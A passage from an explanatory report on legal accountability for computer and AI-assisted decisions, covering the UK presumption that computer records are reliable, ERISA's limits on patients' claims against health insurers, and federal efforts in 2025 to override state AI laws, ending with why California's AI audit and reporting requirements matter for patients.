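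Parliament cancelled hundreds more convictions by law in May 2024, but that law did not change the presumption. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether to change it. Changing it is difficult because courts use computer records constantly, and requiring an expert for every breath test or text message would be slow and expensive. A group of lawyers and computer scientists has proposed a sensible compromise. Whoever relies on a computer's records would first disclose its known faults and any audits, and would have to prove that the computer was reliable only if those disclosures gave grounds for doubt.

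### Federal law and the states

In the United States, ERISA, the federal law that covers private employers' health plans, can block a patient's claim even when the evidence is good. Ruby Calad was one of the patients in *Aetna Health v. Davila* (2004). Her doctor wanted her to stay in hospital longer after surgery, but a Cigna nurse decided that she didn't meet the plan's criteria. Calad went home, developed complications and had to return. The Supreme Court held that ERISA prevented her from suing under Texas law for the harm.

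Under ERISA, such a patient can usually recover only the benefit the plan should have paid for. A wrongful refusal therefore costs the insurer little more than approving the claim would have, even when the patient is seriously injured. State insurance laws like California's SB 1120 do not apply to plans that employers fund themselves, which cover most Americans who get insurance through work. Medicare Advantage is also largely exempt from state law, so the Lokken plaintiffs are left with contract claims.

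The Trump administration wants federal law to override many state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a proposed freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill, and a later attempt to put an override in the annual defence bill also failed. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also asked officials to draft a federal law that would replace many of them, and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states whose laws the administration considered too burdensome.

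An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the states' rules remain binding unless Congress overrides them or a court strikes them down. States still passed laws on health insurance in 2026 despite the threat. Besides the states in the table above, Alabama passed a law that takes effect on 1 October 2026, and Georgia and Utah passed laws that take effect on 1 January 2027.

An override could do more harm by cancelling the record-keeping and reporting requirements than by cancelling AB 316. Without AB 316, California courts would probably still refuse to let companies blame their software, using ordinary negligence and contract law. But no ordinary rule makes an insurer keep audit logs, tell a regulator where it uses AI, or report how many refusals the software assisted. Without those requirements, patients would lose evidence that they have few other ways to get.
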